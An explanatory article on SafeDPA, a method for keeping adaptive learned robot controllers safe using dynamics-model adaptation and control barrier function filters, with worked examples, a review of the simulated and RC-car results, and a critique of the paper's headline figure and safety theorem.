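# SafeDPA and Guanya Shi's work on safe adaptation of learned robot controllers

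## Why a robot that adapts can still be unsafe

Guanya Shi is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, where he leads the Learning and Control for Agile Robotics (LeCAR) Lab. The lab builds controllers for fast robots by combining machine learning with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems. Shi lists three goals in his CMU Robotics Institute profile: a unified framework for learning and control, algorithms "with formal guarantees such as safety, stability, and robustness", and agile robots with new capabilities.

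*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, including Shi, 2023) presents SafeDPA, a system designed to keep a robot safe while it adapts to changing physical conditions. SafeDPA adapts a learned controller to the robot's surroundings and checks each action before the robot carries it out. Safety here means only that the robot's physical state, such as its position or tilt, stays inside a permitted set. A car that never touches an obstacle is safe even if it never reaches its goal.

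The controller is a policy, a learned function that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes. Engineers usually train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. A legged robot learning this way on real ground would fall often and damage itself, so engineers train the policy in a simulator. The real world differs from the simulator. For example, the floor may be slicker, or the robot may be carrying a load on its back or dragging something behind it. These physical conditions are called the environment configuration, and a difference between the conditions in training and in use is called a distribution shift.

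One common remedy, domain randomisation, varies friction, load and other conditions during training until the policy copes with the whole range. This makes the policy cautious, because a single behaviour has to be tolerable on both ice and carpet. A policy that could detect which surface the robot was on would do better.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) gave a four-legged robot roughly that ability with *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), and SafeDPA borrows its central idea. Training has two phases, both in simulation.

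In the first phase, the policy has access to privileged information from the simulator. This is the environment configuration e, a list of 17 numbers covering the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local terrain height. An encoder network compresses e into a latent vector z of 8 numbers. The policy uses z, the robot's current state and its previous action to choose the next action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.

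A real robot doesn't have the friction coefficient of the floor it is about to step on, so the second phase trains a second network, the adaptation module, to replace the encoder. A joint's actual movement differs from the movement the policy commands, and the difference depends on the load, the friction and the motors. The recent history of states and actions therefore contains information about the environment configuration. The module learns to estimate the latent from the last 50 time steps of this history, which is half a second of motion. Kumar and colleagues trained it on runs in which the policy acted on the module's own estimates, which were random at first. If they had used only runs with the correct latent, the training data would have included only smooth walking, with no examples of a robot stumbling.

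On the real robot, the adaptation module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy runs at 100 steps a second using the latest estimate. In simulated tests where conditions changed mid-run and went slightly beyond the training ranges, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 76.2% for a policy given the true latent, 62.4% for domain randomisation, and 52.1% for RMA with its adaptation module switched off. The physical robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts. It also carried 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, although training payloads went up to only 6 kg.

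RMA is trained without a safety constraint. Its reward is the sum of ten terms. One increases with forward speed, up to 0.35 metres per second, and the other nine penalise things like sideways drift, wasted work, hard footfalls and slipping feet. None of them concerns areas the robot must stay out of. Simulated episodes do end early if the body sinks below 0.28 metres or tips too far, which cuts off further reward, so training favours policies that stay upright. But training maximises average reward, so a policy can score well overall and still fail in some episodes. In simulation, RMA beat every rival that lacked the true latent, yet it failed in about a quarter of its episodes.

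Suppose the same robot were walking toward the edge of a loading dock. Its latent would reflect the load and the slipperiness of the concrete, so its gait would suit the conditions, but it would still walk off the edge. The 30 numbers in its state describe joints, tilt and foot contact, but not its position on the dock. Kumar and colleagues name vision as the next step, after falls caused by sudden drops on stairs and by rocks that blocked several legs. A camera would help the robot detect the edge, but the policy would still need something to keep the robot from ever crossing it.

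The estimate can also be wrong. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the method to two-legged robots, which are inherently less stable, and found that an imperfect latent estimate can hurt performance. RMA does not bound how large this error can get or what the robot may do while the error lasts.

### What classic adaptive control guarantees

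Engineers had adaptive controllers with mathematical guarantees long before they had learned controllers. A classic adaptive controller adjusts its parameters as it runs. For suitable systems, theorems show that the system stays stable and that its tracking error, the gap between the intended and actual paths, shrinks. The LeCAR Lab contrasts this with deep learning, which it describes as often too slow to update on board the robot.

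Xiao and colleagues point out that these methods need the equations of motion in analytical form, and often need the unknown quantities to enter those equations linearly. An unknown mass enters linearly because force equals mass times acceleration, so a controller can correct its estimate of the mass from the error it observes. There is no such convenient equation for a foot sinking into mud.

Even where the theorems apply, they may guarantee something other than safety. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for safe robot control, stresses that a system can be stable without being safe, and vice versa. For example, a car whose tracking error is guaranteed to shrink to zero may still hit an obstacle while the error is shrinking.

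### Putting a price on violations during training

The most direct way to teach a policy to avoid obstacles is to subtract from its reward whenever it hits one, but the right penalty is hard to choose in advance. Suppose a policy can gain 10 points by taking a shortcut that ends in a collision 5% of the time. With a penalty of 100, the expected loss is only 5 points, so the policy learns to take the shortcut. A penalty of 250 raises the expected loss to 12.5 points, which is enough to prevent this, but it may also keep the policy from entering a narrow gap that it needs to pass through.

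Lagrangian methods let the training process find the penalty. The designer sets a budget d for the expected cost of violations and asks for the policy π with the highest expected reward R(π) among those whose expected cost C(π) stays within d. Training then works on the combined objective

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that training adjusts as well. After each round λ rises in proportion to C(π) − d if the policy overspent, and falls, though never below zero, if it underspent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation".

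A multiplier set this way tends to oscillate. Because λ accumulates past errors, it is still high after the policy has become cautious enough, which makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be. Then λ falls, the policy takes more risks again, and λ has to rise again. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a partial fix, which makes the multiplier also respond to the present error and to how fast the error is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates disturbances to the training process and compensates for them, but tests it only in simulation and leaves real robots to future work.

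Even without the swings, the budget would still apply only to an average. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that meets its budget in all six settings tested from the HASARD benchmark, in several of them with more reward and less cost than a human baseline. These are good results, but they concern mean cost, and a budget of one collision per hundred runs still permits that one collision. In principle a budget of zero would solve this, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations practically never happen. But training gets near zero at best, and the average is measured on a finite number of runs. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a network to give each state its own multiplier. That network makes the swings worse,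 and the paper's main contribution is a way to damp them.

A more basic problem for a robot that has to adapt is that the average is taken over the training conditions. After deployment, nothing adjusts the penalty λ, so when a new load lengthens the braking distance, the policy keeps making the trade-offs that suited the old load. Xiao and colleagues therefore leave the average out of the constraint. They aim to maximise expected reward while keeping the state in the permitted set at every time step.

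### Checking each action at run time

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would put safety at risk. Hsu and colleagues note that this split is useful in practice because an ideal filter needs no information about the robot's task, and the policy can pursue the task without information about the safety constraint.

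The filter has to look ahead because most dangerous actions do no immediate harm. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues describe a car that steers wrongly for a fraction of a second in a bend. The car is still on the road, but it may already be in a state from which no steering can keep it there.

The term "safe set" has two meanings in these papers. In SafeDPA, Xiao and colleagues use it for the set of permitted states, which they write as C. Hsu and colleagues use it only for the states from which the robot can remain in permitted states forever. A drone that is flying at a wall too fast to stop, but has not yet hit it, is in the first set but not the second. Here, "safe set" means the permitted states, as in SafeDPA. A filter needs a region inside the safe set that is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the region never leaves it.

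A control barrier function, or CBF, is a way to obtain such a region. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the region and negative outside it, so that h measures the remaining margin. Engineers first developed CBFs for continuous time, and Agrawal and Sreenath, in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended them to systems that move in steps, as a computer-controlled robot does. The condition for each step is

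h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(state), with η between 0 and 1.

Each step may use up at most a fraction η of the remaining margin. If the robot starts with margin h₀ and every step obeys this condition, then after t steps the margin is at least (1 − η)ᵗh₀, which is never negative, and this proves forward invariance. A small η makes the robot slow down early, and an η close to 1 lets it come almost up to the boundary in a single step.

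For example, a robot might move along a line with a wall at position 5. If its position is x and its action is a, each step moves it to x' = x + 0.1a. The natural barrier function is the distance to the wall, h = 5 − x. At x = 4.5, h is 0.5, so with η = 0.2 the next h must be at least (1 − η) × 0.5 = 0.4. The next h will be 0.5 − 0.1a, so the filter allows any a up to 1. If the policy outputs 2, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted action, 1, and the robot moves to 4.6. The limit on a is then 0.8, and it keeps shrinking as the robot gets closer to the wall.

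If the policy keeps asking for 2, the positions are as follows.

| Step | No filter | Filter with η = 0.2 | Filter with η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 4.68 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.744 | 4.99 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 4.795 | 4.999 |

Without a filter, the robot hits the wall on the third step. The stricter filter overrides the policy on the first step, while the looser one doesn't intervene until the third and then has to brake hard.

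The example is easy partly because this robot can stop instantly. If the robot has momentum, so that the action changes its speed and the speed changes its position, h = 5 − x no longer works. At x = 4.5 with a speed of 2, the next position is 4.7 whatever the robot does now, the margin falls to 0.3, and no action satisfies the condition. A usable barrier function for this robot must account for speed. Wabersich and colleagues describe finding valid barrier functions as an open research question, especially for robots whose motors have limits.

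The example also assumes that the prediction is exact. The filter checks an action before the robot takes it, so it has to rely on the predicted next state, x + 0.1a. A heavier load or a slicker floor can change the 0.1, and then the filter is checking a state that the robot will not reach. Xiao and colleagues criticize earlier filters for failing under modest changes of this kind, and with SafeDPA they try to make the prediction adapt along with the policy.

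## How SafeDPA adapts, filters and performs

A filter that adapts needs a dynamics model that adapts: a function that predicts the robot's next state from its present state and action, under the physical conditions of the moment. Xiao and colleagues assume that the robot's true motion has the form

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, eₜ) + g(xₜ, eₜ)aₜ,

where x is the state, a the action and e the environment configuration. The term f is where the robot would go if the action were zero, and g sets how strongly the action changes that. Engineers call such dynamics control-affine, because the action enters only linearly, so doubling the action doubles its effect. A gust of wind changes only f. Dragging a heavy chair changes both terms, because the car coasts less far and also responds less to its throttle.

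SafeDPA learns f and g with neural networks. It has four phases: two in simulation, one with real data, and one on the working robot.

### Phase 1: a dynamics model, then a policy

An agent that acts at random drives the simulated robot, and the simulator draws a new environment configuration at every step. Each record in the resulting dataset holds a state, an environment configuration, an action and the next state. An encoder network μ compresses the configuration e into a latent z. Two more networks, written here as f̂ and ĝ, take the state and the latent and output estimates of f and g. All three train together to minimise the average of

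‖xₜ₊₁ − f̂(xₜ, zₜ) − ĝ(xₜ, zₜ)aₜ‖², with zₜ = μ(eₜ),

which is the squared distance between the actual next state and the predicted one.

Xiao and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the policy by reinforcement learning, with the state and the latent as its inputs. The policy maximises expected reward as usual. The filter, which comes later, is responsible for keeping the robot in the safe set.

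This departs from RMA, where the encoder and the policy learn together from the reward. Xiao and colleagues tried joint training in early experiments and found that the resulting latent held too little information to predict motion accurately. They give no figures for this, but it fits Kumar and colleagues' description of RMA's latent, which "only encodes how the behavior should change". Suppose the best action is full throttle under both light and moderate drag. A latent trained on reward alone can be the same in both cases, since the policy acts the same way in both. But the car travels a different distance in the next step, and a filter has to predict that distance. Training the encoder on prediction error makes the latent reflect the difference in drag.

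### Phase 2: inferring the latent from recent motion

The real robot has no access to e, so SafeDPA, like RMA, needs an adaptation module φ. This convolutional network estimates the latent as ẑ from the last k states and actions. To train it, the trained policy controls the simulated robot while the simulator records the history and the true configuration. The module learns to minimise the average of ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖², where zₜ again comes from the frozen encoder. Data collection and training alternate over several rounds.

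In this phase the simulator draws a new configuration once per episode instead of once per step. Rapid changes did no harm in phase 1 because the encoder received e directly, but a history of states and actions can be used to estimate drag only if the drag stays roughly constant while the history builds up. The configuration is fixed within each episode, so the module never trains on a load that drops off halfway through a run.

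### Phase 3: fine-tuning on real data

Real recordings contain states and actions but no environment configuration, so there is no correct latent for the adaptation module to match. Xiao and colleagues instead train f̂, ĝ and φ together to predict the next state. The adaptation module estimates ẑ from the real history, the dynamics model uses ẑ to make the prediction, and training reduces the squared error against the state the robot actually reached. The recordings can come from remote control or random driving, because the physics doesn't depend on how the actions are chosen.

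For the radio-controlled (RC) car in the final experiments, the simulated dataset had 20 million state-action pairs and the real one had 0.1% as many, or about 20,000. At the car's 20 control steps a second, this would be roughly 17 minutes of driving. The car drove in circles on open ground, following pre-programmed commands, with nothing attached to it.

The policy is not fine-tuned. It learned to act on the encoder's latents, and the phase 3 loss has no term that keeps the module's new estimates close to them. Fine-tuning could therefore improve the predictions while giving the policy inputs slightly different from those it was trained on. Xiao and colleagues do not test for this.

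### Phase 4: choosing the closest permitted action

On the working robot, the adaptation module updates ẑ, the policy proposes an action, and the filter checks it against the CBF condition from the previous section. Xiao and colleagues use a barrier function of the form h(x) = pᵀx + q, where p is a list of weights, one for each number in the state, and q is a constant. At each step the filter solves

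minimise ‖a − π(xₜ, ẑₜ)‖ over all actions a in 𝒜,

subject to pᵀf̂(xₜ, ẑₜ) + pᵀĝ(xₜ, ẑₜ)a + q ≥ (1 − η)h(xₜ) + ε.

Here π(xₜ, ẑₜ) is the action the policy proposes, and 𝒜 is the set of actions the motors can carry out. The left side of the constraint is the predicted value of h at the next step. The right side is the least value the CBF condition allows, plus a robust margin ε to allow for prediction error. Because the dynamics are control-affine and h is linear, the constraint is linear in a, so the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Xiao and colleagues print the constant on the left as pᵀq, which must be an error, since h contains only q.

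With one constraint and no motor limits, the answer can be written down directly. Let c = ĝᵀp, which measures how much each part of the action changes the margin, and let s be the amount by which the policy's proposal falls short of the constraint. If s is zero or negative, the proposal goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter outputs

a = π + (s / ‖c‖²)c.

The RC car's action consists of a target speed and a steering angle, and this formula adjusts each in proportion to its effect on the margin.

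The robot from the previous section, which moves along a line toward a wall at position 5, can illustrate why adaptation is useful. Suppose a wind pushes it 0.05 toward the wall at every step, so that its next position is x + 0.05 + 0.1a. The robot is at 4.5, so h = 0.5. With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, the next h must be at least 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.42. A filter whose model includes the wind predicts that the next h will be 0.45 − 0.1a and allows actions up to 0.3, while a filter whose model omits the wind predicts 0.5 − 0.1a and allows actions up to 0.8. If the robot takes the action 0.8, it ends at 4.63 with h = 0.37, which is below even the 0.40 that the CBF condition requires without the margin, because an ε of 0.02 is too small to cover a prediction error of 0.05.

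Xiao and colleagues took this form of barrier from *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* by Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019). Cheng and colleagues wanted to keep a robot safe while it was still learning, so they ran their filter during training as well. Their ε is a heavily penalized slack variable that loosens the constraint, so their program can always return an action, even when full safety is impossible. SafeDPA's ε tightens the constraint, and its program has no slack variable, so there is no solution if no action in 𝒜 satisfies the constraint. Xiao and colleagues do not specify what the robot does then.

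In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) compared several adaptive filters on a simulated drone, using the unfiltered command whenever the solver found no solution. Every collision they observed with the three rival adaptive filters followed such a solver failure near an obstacle.

SafeDPA's filter also differs from that of Cheng and colleagues in how it models the robot. Their filter adds a learned correction to a known model, and this correction depends only on the robot's state. It has no input for a changed load or wind, whereas SafeDPA's model receives this information through its latent.

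The linear barrier limits the shape of the safe region. Its boundary is flat, so several such barriers together can enclose only a region with flat sides and no dents. If the state contains just the robot's position and motion, they cannot describe all the free floor around an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues test SafeDPA on an obstacle in the middle of the floor but do not explain how they choose p and q for it. One workable choice would be to redraw a line between the car and the obstacle as the car moves.

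### Simulated tests

The first test used an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must balance upright, under wind of fixed strength from any direction. Safety meant staying within 45 degrees of upright. Because the reward already favours staying upright, a good policy might have stayed safe without the filter. Xiao and colleagues therefore replaced the policy with random actions, so that safety depended on the filter.

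The researchers tested the same filter structure with different dynamics models. Four "Fix" models were each trained with wind from one direction (45, 135, 225 or 315 degrees), and a "Mix" model was trained on many directions without an adaptation module, much like domain randomisation. SafeDPA had no safety violations in any wind direction, while the Fix and Mix models kept the pendulum safe only in some. This is the clearest evidence for the central idea, because the systems differed only in how they predicted motion.

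A harder version placed a forbidden zone just above the pendulum's starting position, blocking the shortest route to upright, so the pendulum had to swing the long way round. The success rate matters here as much as the safety rate, because a filter alone could have left the pendulum safe but stuck at the edge of the zone. SafeDPA scored 100% on both. The Fix and Mix models were unsafe in some winds, and plain RMA was unsafe in all of them. Xiao and colleagues also trained versions of RMA with penalties of different sizes for violations, but these were either too aggressive or too cautious, which is the difficulty with penalizing violations described earlier.

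After the pendulum, whose state has only two numbers, Xiao and colleagues tested SafeDPA in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A point robot with a 17-number state had to reach a target and avoid hazards while an unknown force pushed it. They compared SafeDPA with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and three designed to handle constraints, Constrained Policy Optimization and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. SafeDPA had the highest safety rate, 97.5%. PPO and TRPO reached the target slightly more often but frequently entered hazards, and the constrained algorithms did well on either safety or performance but not both. None of the five has an adaptation module, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of filtering from the benefit of estimating the force.

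Xiao and colleagues also mapped how much each combination of throttle and steering would change h under a force from 135 degrees. They used the model trained on exactly that force as the reference, and only SafeDPA's map closely resembled the reference model's map. At full throttle in the example they show, turning left was safer than turning right, and only SafeDPA and the reference model predicted this. However, the reference is itself a learned model, and the comparison was by eye at one force direction.

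### The RC car

The real-world test used a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle in the middle of the floor. A motion-capture system tracked its position, and an on-board computer ran the controller 20 times a second. In simulation, the environment configuration was a random drag force. The real car drove with nothing attached, or dragged a cardboard box, a chair or a heavier chair. Neither the simulator nor the fine-tuning data included any of these objects.

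Xiao and colleagues compared SafeDPA with a version that skipped phase 3 and with RMA trained with a collision penalty. The table gives the safety rates (the share of trials with no violation) and their means, calculated from the three conditions.

| System | Box | Chair | Plain car | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| SafeDPA without fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
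| RMA with collision penalty | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

RMA reached the goal in every trial despite colliding in most of them, so runs with a violation evidently count as successes. SafeDPA's success rate was 1.00 with the box and with the plain car, but 0.80 with the chair. Without fine-tuning, its success rate was 0.80 with the box and 1.00 with the chair and with the plain car.

SafeDPA had its worst safety rate with the plain car, which is surprising because that condition is closest to the fine-tuning data. The plain car may be the hardest to keep safe, since the other two systems also had their lowest rate, or tied for it, with that car. A car with nothing behind it probably moves further in each control step, so a late or wrong correction has worse consequences.

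SafeDPA's lower safety rate with the plain car, 0.75 against 0.90 with the box, may also be chance. The paper gives no trial counts. Eight of the nine safety rates are multiples of 0.05, which would fit 20 trials per condition, but 0.34 does not fit. With 20 trials, SafeDPA's 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.53 to 0.89 with the plain car and 0.70 to 0.97 with the box, and these overlap. RMA's 0.25 with the plain car would have an interval of about 0.11 to 0.47, entirely below SafeDPA's, so SafeDPA's lead over RMA there would be unlikely to be chance. With only four trials per condition, that lead would be three safe runs against one, which is very weak evidence.

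The paper's table also omits the heavier chair. Xiao and colleagues show a successful SafeDPA run for that condition, but they chose the run as an illustration, and it doesn't establish a safety rate.

### Checking the 300% figure

In the abstract of the conference version, Xiao and colleagues report "a 300% increase in safety rate compared to the baselines, under unseen disturbances". The project page, *Safe Deep Policy Adaption* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2024), repeats this figure and adds comparison videos but no trial counts.

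A 300% increase means four times the original rate. SafeDPA's mean safety rate is about 2.65 times RMA's, a 165% increase. The ratio is 1.8 for the box, 4 for the chair and 3 for the plain car, which averages about 2.9. In the body of the paper, Xiao and colleagues describe the average advantage as threefold, which is close to that average, but a threefold rate is a 200% increase. The 300% claim is also about unseen disturbances, which excludes the plain car. For the box and chair alone, the mean rates are 0.95 for SafeDPA and 0.375 for RMA, a ratio of about 2.5.

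Only the chair condition supports a 300% increase, and only against RMA. The mean safety rate rose by less than 80% against the other baseline, SafeDPA without fine-tuning. The improvement is still large, since on these figures RMA would have a violation in about 67 of every 100 runs and SafeDPA in about 12.

### Where the improvement came from

SafeDPA had about 20,000 samples of real-world data and RMA had none, so the version of SafeDPA without fine-tuning is the fairer comparison for the adaptation module and the filter. That version beat RMA by only 0.16 in mean safety rate. Fine-tuning in phase 3 added another 0.39, roughly 70% of SafeDPA's total advantage on the real car, although the filter turned the better predictions into safer actions.

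The fine-tuned model was also about ten times more accurate at predicting future states on real recordings that mixed the plain car, box and chair. In Xiao and colleagues' example trajectory, the untuned model overestimated how far the car would travel, which they suggest may reflect wrong values for friction or inertia. This error is on the side of caution when the car is heading straight at an obstacle, but if the model exaggerates how far a swerve will carry the car, the filter can permit a swerve that comes too late.

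Encouragingly, data from an unloaded car improved safety with a box and a chair attached. This is probably because the simulator's errors about the car itself affected every condition, so correcting them helped in all of them. The experiment doesn't show how far this extends, for instance to a swinging load or a different floor.

The *LBA-CBF* filter, whose developers include SafeDPA co-author John Dolan, refits the dynamics during the run instead. AL-Sunni and colleagues start from equations of motion with unknown values for things like wind, drag and payload, and build a bank of candidate models with different values (11,341 in the main simulation). At every step, the filter scores each candidate by how well it predicted the last five transitions, a tenth of a second of motion, and applies the CBF condition to the best one. It can also apply the condition to every candidate that scored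 nearly as well, which makes it more cautious. Five steps after the wind changes, the score no longer includes data from the old wind. The drawback is that an engineer has to write down the equations and choose a range of values that covers the conditions the robot will encounter, whereas SafeDPA learns its model from simulated data.

AL-Sunni and colleagues report that their simulated drone, carrying an unknown payload through five gates while the wind reversed three times, reached the goal safely from all 26 random starting points. The best rival adaptive filter had an 88% success rate. The 26 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. In a test with a real drone and a fan, their filter kept the drone out of the forbidden area in all eight flights, while the same filter with a fixed model let it enter in six of eight. They didn't compare their filter with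 SafeDPA, so these results don't show which method performs better.

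## What SafeDPA's safety theorem guarantees under distribution shift

Xiao and colleagues prove that a robot using SafeDPA never leaves the safe set, assuming that the learned model's error stays within certain limits and that several other conditions hold. The real car violated its safety constraint in some trials, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the guarantee applies only under those assumptions.

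### The theorem and its proof

The first assumption bounds three errors for every state, action and environment configuration. The learned f̂ differs from the true f by less than ε_f, the learned ĝ from the true g by less than ε_g, and the adaptation module's estimate ẑ from the encoder's latent z by less than ε_z. Xiao and colleagues measure all three in the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

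The second assumption is that f, g, f̂ and ĝ are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that each has a constant L such that changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most L times that amount. Without this limit, a tiny error in the latent could cause a large error in the predicted state.

Let A be the size of the largest action the motors can carry out. Theorem 1 guarantees forward invariance of the safe set if the robust margin satisfies

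ε > ε_f pᵀ1 + ε_g A pᵀ1 + ε_z(L_f + L_f̂) + ε_z A(L_g + L_ĝ),

where pᵀ1 is the sum of the entries of p, the weights in the barrier function h(x) = pᵀx + q. The first two terms are for errors in the dynamics model and the last two for errors in the latent.

In the proof, let E be the largest possible error in the predicted value of h. The filter allows only actions for which the predicted next h is at least (1 − η)h + ε. The true next h can be lower than the prediction by at most E, so it is at least (1 − η)h + ε − E. If ε is larger than E, the true h also meets the CBF condition and can never become negative. The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so the guarantee would hold even if the policy proposed random actions.

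### Errors in the printed statement

The theorem and its proof have the wrong sign on ε. They require the predicted h to be at least (1 − η)h − ε, whereas the quadratic program the robot solves has +ε. With the minus sign, a larger ε loosens the constraint, and a large enough ε would permit every action, so the theorem as printed is false. The minus sign may have been copied from Cheng and colleagues, whose constraint ends in −ε because their ε is a slack variable.

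The factor pᵀ1 is also wrong, because positive and negative entries of p cancel in the sum. Suppose p = (1, −1) and the model's prediction is 0.05 too high for the first number in the state and 0.05 too low for the second. The prediction of h is then off by 0.10, but pᵀ1 is zero, so the printed bound requires no margin for this error. For the robot and the wall, where h = 5 − x, the only entry of p is −1, so the printed bound would require a smaller margin as the model got worse.

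The right factor is the largest absolute entry of p, written ‖p‖∞. In the example it is 1, and 1 × 0.10 equals the error in h. Cheng and colleagues avoid the cancellation by taking the absolute value of each entry of p.

The latent terms need the same factor, and the printed bound gives them none. Multiplying p and q by 10 leaves the safe region unchanged but makes every error in h ten times as large, and the printed latent terms would stay the same. A corrected condition is

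ε > ‖p‖∞ [ε_f + Aε_g + ε_z(L_f̂ + A L_ĝ)].

The constants L_f and L_g drop out because an error in the latent affects only the learned functions. Keeping them would do no harm.

Xiao and colleagues also state the conclusion for the whole safe set C, but they prove only that a robot stays in C if it starts in the region where h is non-negative, which lies inside C.

These faults can all be fixed, and the idea of the proof still holds. The deployed filter already has the right sign, but the wrong factors would matter to an engineer who used the printed formula to choose ε.

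### What adaptation buys

The robot moving along a line toward a wall at position 5 illustrates what happens when the error exceeds the margin. Its model predicts a next position of x + 0.1a, η is still 0.2, and ε is 0.05. Suppose the policy keeps trying to move forward, so the filter always holds the robot at the limit of the constraint. At every step, a push that the model does not predict moves the robot an extra distance d toward the wall.

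The filter chooses the action that makes the predicted next h equal to 0.8h + 0.05, so the true next h is 0.8h + 0.05 − d. The robot comes to rest where h stops changing, at a distance of (ε − d)/η from the wall.

| Situation | ε | Unpredicted push d | Resting distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weak push, not predicted | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Strong push, not predicted | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.75 (beyond the wall) |
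| Strong push, all but 0.02 predicted | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Strong push, not predicted, wide margin | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| No push, wide margin | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |

A robot that starts 0.5 from the wall and meets the strong push unprepared hits the wall on the third step. A designer could prevent this without adaptation by raising ε to 0.20, but then the robot would stop 1.00 short of the wall whenever there was no push, and couldn't do jobs that required it to get closer. With adaptation, the smaller margin is enough for both conditions.

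Cheng and colleagues proved more generally that if the robot misses the CBF condition by at most s at each step, h never falls below −s/η. In the strong push, s is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, which gives the −0.75 in the table. A small η, which makes the filter intervene early, therefore also makes it recover slowly. With η = 0.9, the robot would end up only 0.17 beyond the wall.

The resting distance of 0.15 also assumes that adaptation has already finished. Suppose the robot is resting at 0.25 when the strong push begins. After one step with the old prediction it is at 0.05, and after a second it is at −0.11, beyond the wall, so the adaptation module has only one step to correct its estimate. The theorem covers this case only if ε_z is large enough to include the error just after a change, when the recent history still reflects the old conditions.

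### When no action satisfies the constraint

The theorem applies only while the quadratic program has a solution, and Xiao and colleagues do not prove that it always has one. Holding position against the strong push takes an action of −2. If the motors can produce only −1, the robot drifts 0.1 toward the wall at every step, even with a perfect prediction of the push. With ε = 0.05, the program has no solution once the robot is within 0.75 of the wall.

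A wide margin can cause the same problem in still air. With ε = 0.20 and the same motors, no action satisfies the constraint when the robot is 0.4 from the wall, even though it could stand still. So raising ε to cover a larger prediction error can leave the filter with no allowed action in safe states.

Cheng and colleagues say their method makes a significant assumption, that the safe region is valid. The assumption is stronger for SafeDPA because the region may have to change with the load. If a heavy chair lengthens the braking distance, some states that were recoverable no longer are. SafeDPA updates its prediction of the next state, but h does not depend on the latent.

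In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) later made the safety certificate itself depend on conditions. Their learned function estimates which states are recoverable, and its inputs include the friction coefficient, the size of possible disturbances and the shape of the track boundary. They ran it on a full-scale vehicle near its handling limit. They report transfer to new boundary shapes, not to an unknown load.

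### When the action takes effect too late

The filter also needs the action to change h within one step. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) defines the relative degree of h as the number of steps before any part of the action affects it. *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021) explains that if this number is two or more, a one-step condition does not limit the current action. Breeden (2021), in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, adds that the plain constraint then cannot serve as a barrier function if momentum can carry the robot out of the safe set.

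This could affect the RC car. Its state is its position, heading and speed, and a new target speed changes the speed first, with most of the change in position coming later. If p puts weight only on position, the action's effect on h, c = ĝᵀp, is close to zero. The filter's correction, (s/‖c‖²)c, then becomes very large, and its direction may depend mostly on small errors in ĝ.

One remedy that keeps h linear is to include the speed v, for example h = 5 − x − kv with a positive constant k. Braking then raises h at once. But stopping distance grows roughly with the square of the speed and kv only linearly, so any given k is adequate only up to some speed. *Feasibility Enhancement* instead places the condition on a later step, when the action has had an effect. SafeDPA would then have to predict several steps ahead, which Theorem 1 does not cover and which would let errors accumulate.

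### An obstacle in the middle of the floor

A linear h describes a half-space, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. So if an obstacle lies on the straight line from start to goal, no half-space can contain both ends and exclude the obstacle. Adding heading and speed to h doesn't help, because the same argument applies in the larger state space.

In such a layout, the line between car and obstacle would have to change during the run, and p and q would change with it. The theorem treats p and q as fixed, but it extends to a moving line if, at each step, the new h is non-negative at the car's current state and the new program has a solution. Neither condition is guaranteed for a car with momentum. For example, if the new line takes speed into account, a fast car may already be on the wrong side of it.

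### Who certifies the error for an unseen load

The first assumption is the hardest to check because it covers every environment configuration, including loads that appear in no dataset. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that "quantifying exact error bounds is a challenging machine learning problem" and suggest estimating ε statistically from the fine-tuning data. The RC car's fine-tuning data included no load, so an estimate from them is weak evidence of the error with a chair attached. The theorem also requires a worst-case bound, and an estimate from any finite sample can support only a probabilistic one.

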